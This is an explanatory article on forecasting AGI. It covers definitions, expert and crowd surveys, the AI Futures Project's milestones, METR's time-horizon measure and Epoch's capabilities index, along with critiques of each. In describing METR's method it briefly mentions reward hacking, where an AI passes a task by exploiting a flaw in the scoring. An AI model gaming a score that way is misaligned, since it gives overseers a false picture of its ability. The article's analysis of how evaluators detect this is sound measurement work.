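# Forecasting AGI from trends in specific abilities, and the stages assumed to follow it

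## What AGI means and what this kind of forecast claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and predictions of when it will arrive differ much more. One popular way to predict a date is to extend the trend in a single ability that researchers have tracked for some years, such as completing long software tasks, and estimate when it will cross a chosen threshold. Many forecasters then assume that AGI leads to further stages, the last of which is artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

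The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, published one such forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

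Those dates rest on two inferences. The first goes from trends in particular abilities to SAR. For instance, Lifland and colleagues drew a straight line for AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. They got mid-2028 by extending people's own reports of how much faster AI makes them work. The second inference goes from SAR to whatever comes after it. AIs doing research would presumably change the speed of AI research, so the forecasters replaced the straight line with a simulation of how automation feeds back into progress. Forecasts that use the word AGI have the same structure, with a trend giving a year for AGI and a further argument giving a later date for superintelligence.

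Either inference can fail without the other. The trend might reach its threshold on schedule but the later stages stall for lack of computing power, or the date might be off by ten years and the later stages still follow within months. The evidence also differs, because ability trends are based on data points, while nobody has yet watched an all-AI research staff improve its own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he trusted the group's simulation less on the speed of the later stages than on the dates. Metaculus, a site where people post probability forecasts, has separate questions on the date of the first general AI and on how many months will separate a weak AGI from superintelligence.

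### Some vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts double. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour scores well.

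Forecasters usually state a date as a median with a range. The median is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance, and the range often runs from the 25% year to the 75% year. Two forecasts with a median of 2035 would both appear as "2035" in a headline, but one with a range of 2033 to 2037 is confident, while one with a range of 2029 to 2060 means the forecaster has little idea when the event will happen.

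### Fixing the endpoint

A forecaster has to define AGI before predicting when it will arrive. The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A forecaster using this definition still has to decide how much work is "most", whether manual work counts, and who judges whether a system qualifies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but stresses task performance over autonomy. An AI that does superb work under constant supervision could therefore meet the report's definition but not OpenAI's.

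Forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The clearest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

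An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and a consistent forecaster would put full automation no later than HLMI. The respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they say they do not know the cause. One possibility they suggest is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last, which may have made them focus on hard cases. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the extra time that economic deployment takes. That does not fit the questionnaire, because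 the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Answers also depended on how the question was worded, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, such as 20, while the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 34 years, and the second group's put it at 17. The published median of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

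These figures come from answers researchers gave in October 2023, although the journal version came out in October 2025. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The expert median was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

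The 2050 date is hard to compare with earlier expert forecasts of about 2050. The 2026 panel is made up of different people, and its bar is, on paper, lower than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and a tenth of the rest. The panellists also estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then when that would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%, and the 2050 figure applies only to that 80%. If the other 20% counts as "later or never", the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. This is rough, because medians taken across many people do not combine exactly. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the AGI question with yet another bar, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

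Metaculus went the other way and wrote its endpoint like a contract. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the question, and a copy under the same title on the prediction market Manifold lists the conditions. One unified system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask the machine through text, images and audio
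- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer benchmark
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding benchmark, APPS, on the first try

A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts settles the question, so nobody has to argue about the meaning of "general".

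But the conditions may miss what people care about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises them as too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with scientific research for years before it could assemble the model Ferrari. It also considers them too loose because they include no long tasks or original science, so an AI could meet all of them and still be unable to do most remote work. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI. As The Decoder described it, the requirements include solving the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a 2026 listing, the median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI.

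Another approach uses several levels instead of a single threshold. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes as separating depth of performance from breadth of generality. The rows run from "emerging" through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman", and each row has a narrow and a general version. The grid makes it easier to state what a forecast is about. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's bar sits at about the expert level for non-physical work. But the grid did not include a test for determining a system's percentile. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to address this with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities and a procedure for evaluating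 AI systems across them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a way to measure AGI, which it defines as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The method adapts human test batteries for machines and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

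| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

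In August 2026, the score's official page, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed GPT-5's 57% as the latest result, so the published numbers lag well behind current models.

The table shows why extrapolating the total is risky. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through their totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, and progress elsewhere can't make up those ten points. The mathematics domain, by contrast, stops at calculus and GPT-5 already has full marks, so a model that proves new theorems would score no higher there.

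Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates their definition highly for its tested methods and precise reference group, but points out that it leaves open whether an AI may rely on prompting to show an ability. This affects forecasts because a system that performs only when someone sets up each task well is much closer to being built than one that works without that help.

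### Why forecasters now date AC, SAR or TED-AI

For these reasons, the AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term. Its members still use "AGI" to refer loosely to a group of milestones, but they attach dates to narrower ones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, an AC working alone must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

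An AC is easier to forecast from trends than an AI that can do "most cognitive work". The best-known ability trend, the time horizon, measures the length of software task that an AI can complete, which is closer to "all the coding". An AC doesn't have to judge which experiments to run or do any job outside software. A company could have one and still make slow research progress because its people pick poor experiments or lack the computing power to run good ones.

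In the model, a SAR must code as well as an AC and also have research taste equal to that of a staff on which every researcher is as good as the best one. Forecasters care about this milestone because AI research would no longer need people, which could change the pace of everything after it. But the milestone covers only AI research, and a SAR might be mediocre at law or medicine, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 is not a forecast of AGI in 2027. In the November forecast, every forecaster expected SAR in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 went as low as 35%.

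TED-AI comes closest to what most people mean by AGI, but it sets a higher standard than many definitions because it compares the AI with top experts rather than a well-educated adult. For the model, the group defined it in terms of jobs. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote work jobs in the United States. This definition excludes manual work and doesn't require that employers actually use the AI. The group also calls the model's link between skill at AI research and general ability "very rough", so the model's date for TED-AI deserves less trust than its date for AC.

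All three milestones are more precise than "AGI", but they are hard to observe. Their definitions depend on what an AI would achieve if someone placed it in the present day, or on whether a company would rather give up its engineers or the AI. Companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers as a test, so observers will have to infer when a milestone has been reached from staff surveys and internal productivity figures, which the companies control.

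### Other ways to reach a date

Expert surveys are the oldest alternative to trend extrapolation still in wide use. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Researchers know the technology, and a survey of thousands suffers less from self-selection than a poll of AI company leaders. But publishing papers on one kind of algorithm is poor training for judging the whole field, and the 2047 and 2116 answers suggest that many respondents had not thought about the question for long. The survey also contains a crude trend forecast. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI but far from the 93 for full automation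 of labour.

Crowd forecasts rely on forecasting skill instead. About 1,900 people have answered the general AI question on Metaculus, and they can revise their answers at any time. 80,000 Hours notes that such crowds have done well on near-term politics and economics, but that this skill may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. It adds that the people who choose to answer seem unusually keen on AI. The forecasts depend heavily on who is in the crowd. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with little background in AI gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Both used Metaculus's definition, so wording cannot explain the gap, though the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of it. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for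 part of the disagreement in the field, but that people who share a definition and the same data still end up far apart.

Compute-based models start from estimates of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and in 1988 predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report improved on this approach by estimating how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain. Cotra then estimated how fast algorithms would improve, converted this into effective compute, and calculated when developers would have enough. The median was 2050, though this was for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, rather than AGI. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement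 and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which brought the date forward to 2040.

These models are now mostly of historical interest. When Cotra wrote, AI systems were so far from human performance on most work that a comparison with biology was about the best guide to how much computation AGI would need. The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark performance has since become better evidence, and it estimates the requirement by extending the time-horizon trend. Its model still uses effective compute, as the quantity that drives the trend.

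### A checklist for the endpoint

Before drawing any line, a forecaster can put the endpoint to these questions.

- Could an outsider observe it? A product on sale or a public demonstration qualifies. "As productive as the whole engineering staff" does not, unless the company publishes the comparison.
- Does it have its dates fixed? The human standard needs one, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's "based on 2025 performance", or the bar rises as people get better tools. The event needs a rule too: Metaculus counts the day on which someone first describes the system and its capabilities in public, which could be months after the system exists.
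- Which named test settles it, at what pass mark, and who decides if the test goes out of use? Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that top models score near the maximum and the test stops telling them apart, so a forecast that reaches into the 2030s needs a judge as well as a test.

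## Measuring an ability on a scale that can be extended

The simplest way to track an ability is to plot scores on one benchmark and extend the line, but scores can't exceed 100%. If the best model scores 20% one year, 50% the next and 80% the year after, a straight line predicts 110% for the following year. A curve that levels off at 100% avoids this error, but it predicts only when models will reach the top score on that test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

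Scores are just as uninformative at the bottom of the range, so a benchmark measures progress only between its floor and its ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning.

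Even within a benchmark's range, a ten-point gain may not mean the same improvement at every point. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no AI benchmark has a unit like that. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better it is.

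Forecasters mostly use two scales that avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores. The time horizon replaces the score with a length of time, which has no upper limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so harder tests can still measure progress once models have mastered the easier ones.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a programmer about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

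METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AIs, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one tester an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

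Each AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR connects the AI to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results. A program marks every run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the AI passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each AI's passes and failures:

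log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task in minutes. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80%, and negative below 50%. Since log₂(1) is 0, α is the AI's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The fit uses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight on tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

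The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is 2 to the power α/β. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A two-hour task is one doubling longer, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the AI should succeed about 35% of the time. On an eight-hour task, three doublings longer, it should succeed about 14% of the time. For the 80% horizon, the log-odds have to rise from 0 to 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6, so this takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3 halvings, which gives a horizon of about 12 minutes.

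The slope matters a lot here. With β at 1.2, the same 60-minute AI would have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. (Anyone checking this against METR's own formula should know that it uses natural logarithms throughout, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling appears there as 0.87.)

METR plots each AI's horizon against its release date, on an axis where every doubling takes up the same space, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The scale has no built-in maximum, and METR can extend it by adding longer tasks, provided it can find out how long they take people.

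### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours in an AI's "two-hour horizon" refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI can work alone. METR finds that AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

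A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks falls somewhere between the AI reliably doing half of them and having an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying a failed task often doesn't help.

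METR's human testers see each task for the first time, as a freelancer or new hire would. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years might need a fraction of the time. The tasks are also nearly all technical, and horizons for some other kinds of computer work are far shorter.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who helped devise the measure, warns that an employer can't necessarily hand over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the 99% horizon of 18 seconds in the example above comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98% of them, and every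 model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Another problem is that nobody has defined very long horizons. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager over those three years, or could do the whole job alone. The task suite he was describing has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, so its results can't answer this question. A forecaster who sets the threshold for an Automated Coder at some number of months or years has to choose one of these interpretations.

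### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, and it needs no human testers. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, worked out the method on 1,324 existing scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark has one difficulty, D, and that the two determine the score:

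score = σ(α · (C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard and small if they range from easy to hard. This α is different from the one in METR's formula.

The scale depends on the same models being tested on different benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must lie further up the scale. If a new model scores 60% on the hard benchmark, the method can place it above the old one and predict that it would do very well on the easy benchmark, even if it was never tested on it. A computer does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, adjusting every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.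 Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because those models would have been hard to place.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every slope would give the same predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of ten points. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.6, they would score 27% and 51%, a gap of 24. The gap in ability is 1.05 in both cases, so the method can compare models across tests that are too easy for one of them or too hard for the other. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a rescaled version of this scale and updates it with new results.

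The ECI is much cheaper to measure than the time horizon and covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and questions about images. It also requires no assumption about how ability relates to task length, and researchers can extend it by adding harder benchmarks.

The scale's units are hard to interpret. An ability of 2.65, for example, doesn't show what GPT-5 can do. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps between familiar models, so that o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. But it's hard to say what an AI two jumps beyond today's could do. They also tried converting ability into a time horizon by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checking it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, which is between METR's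 estimates of 138 minutes on its original suite and 214 minutes on the larger one. The agreement is good, but a forecast that converts the ECI into hours has the faults of both measures.

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent everything a model can do, though they acknowledge that this is false. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If all developers focused on coding, the index could rise or stall depending on how many coding benchmarks it included.

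Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on a new test, where the S-curve is almost flat, so their scores could come from a hard test or an extremely hard one. These benchmarks matter most for placing the next generation of models on the scale.

### Whether every doubling is the same gain

The time horizon's main advantage is that it is measured in minutes of human work. But a forecaster who fits a straight line to it also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

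In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, so difficulty plotted against the logarithm of task length is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people ten times as long are barely any harder for AIs.

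An AI that can do half of the 3-minute tasks is therefore almost good enough to do half of the 30-minute ones, so a small improvement multiplies its horizon by ten. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but takes a much larger improvement. The two increases look the same on METR's chart, even though they reflect different gains in ability. A run of fast doublings might only mean that models were passing through a range where small improvements lengthen the horizon a lot.

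The flat stretch could be an accident of this set of tasks. To check their curves, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. They tried two versions of the flexible curve. The more elaborate one also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and accounted for the tendency of repeated runs of one AI on one task to have the same result. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes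 the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (where 1 is a perfect match). The match was visibly better than for Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's method may therefore have been measuring general ability on the suite, in units that only look like minutes. If so, the trend holds up fairly well, but individual points on it are less reliable as task lengths.

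They also offer five questions for judging any scale of this kind, which apply just as well if someone replaces human time with another yardstick:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Do one number for an AI's ability and one for a task's difficulty describe the results well enough?
3. Does the yardstick have an objective meaning that is the same for every task, and has someone measured it accurately?
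4. Does the yardstick predict which tasks AIs will fail?
5. Does a given increase mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. The time a task takes humans predicts failure well across METR's suite as a whole but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so increases within that range mean something different. Critics have mostly challenged the assumptions that Nguyen and Fithian leave untested. For example, Nathan Witkin objected in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study passed 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the longer tasks.

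A forecast has to go beyond the longest tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied, which stops at about 30 hours. They see no reason why the relationship should stay straight after that. A new flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little change in ability, and a steep one would make progress seem to stall. METR has since started to fill in this part of the scale with its November 2026 update, which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's own account of that work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

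### Too few long tasks, and rough human times

The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the horizons of most leading models of 2025. The blogger shash42 pointed this out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), and added that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on a few similar problems could raise its horizon a good deal without making it better at much else.

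A few tasks can change the result substantially, even without gaming. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When Alexander Barry of METR excluded the publicly available tasks, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems. The previous model had failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 passed it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model is just very good at this type of problem.

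METR can't easily fix the shortage, because timing a long task requires someone to do it. According to a reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the existing, incomplete human timings took several researcher-years. Of the 31 tasks in the larger suite that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. The rest have estimated lengths, and some of the estimates are odd. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a programmer who contributed a task complains that METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

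Barry tried to work out how large such errors usually are. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest listed times are probably shorter than listed, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its listed time is too high. This inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR treats that range as only a rough indication.

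The human testers' failures also complicate the measurement. According to a review of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid testers extra for speed or success, but some still gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below the rate people actually achieved.

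Comparing a model's success rate with that of human testers is sensible, but the data can't support it. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, because its success rate hardly ever fell below that of METR's testers. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure would drop to 36 minutes. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives both figures and concludes that METR needs better human data, which seems right. METR's own method is much less sensitive to how well the testers did, because it uses them only to set the lengths of the tasks. But if they dawdled, those lengths are too long and every horizon is too high.

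Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. A tester who runs out of time after eight hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, but METR's average ignores this. If one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, the successful times under an eight-hour limit would look the same for both, although the second task takes about nine times as long on average. METR left the failures out because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That's a fair reason not to treat every failure as evidence of a long task, but the remaining times are still too short.

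### What happens near the ceiling

The time horizon has no maximum in theory, but any given set of tasks can measure it only up to a certain length. Once an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, they provide little evidence of where its success rate falls to 50%, and the margin of error grows. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR then more than doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours, and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, noted this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the central estimate literally. By May 2026 METR had put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were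 unreliable.

Near the ceiling, an AI's 50% horizon can fall when the AI does better. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Under the formula, a strong AI should pass nearly all very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, though METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

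The 80% horizon is in some ways less reliable than the 50% horizon, though it sounds more practical. Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought", and because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, getting better at very hard tasks can lower it. Critics disagree about whether it is too low or too high. Barry's corrections mostly raise it, while the statistician Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Until someone settles this, a forecast that depends on an 80% threshold should have a wider range than one that uses 50%.

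### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

For forecasting, how fast horizons are growing matters more than whether a model's horizon is 7 hours or 12. Many of the faults above affect the growth rate very differently from the individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be doubled too, and the trend line would move up the chart without changing its slope.

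METR treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, treated the times as uncertain, included the failed attempts, and recalculated the horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

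An error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four to seven months, that error shifts the date when the trend line crosses any given threshold by only five to eight months in either direction.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more worrying because they change the slope of the trend line. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so over the whole history a factor-of-two error in the long tasks relative to the short ones would change the slope by only about 8%. The same error would matter much more in a forecast that relies on the last year or so. On the larger suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That is only 2.6 doublings, and the error would add or remove one of them. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress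 sped up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

ErnestScribbler describes one bias of this kind that we can't rule out from the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Checking this would require data on which tester did which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

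## Extending the trend into the future

To forecast from a chart of time horizons, someone has to choose which models to include, how far back to start, which success rate to use and what shape of curve to draw. METR has made its own choices, but others are defensible, and some of them move the forecast by years.

### Models, window and success rate

METR fits its trend to models that were the best available when they came out. This suits a forecast of what the best AI will be able to do, because including the many small, cheap models that companies also release would make progress look slower than it is. But a model sometimes holds the record partly through lucky measurement error, so the newest points are more likely to be too high than too low. The data also has gaps. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no horizon.

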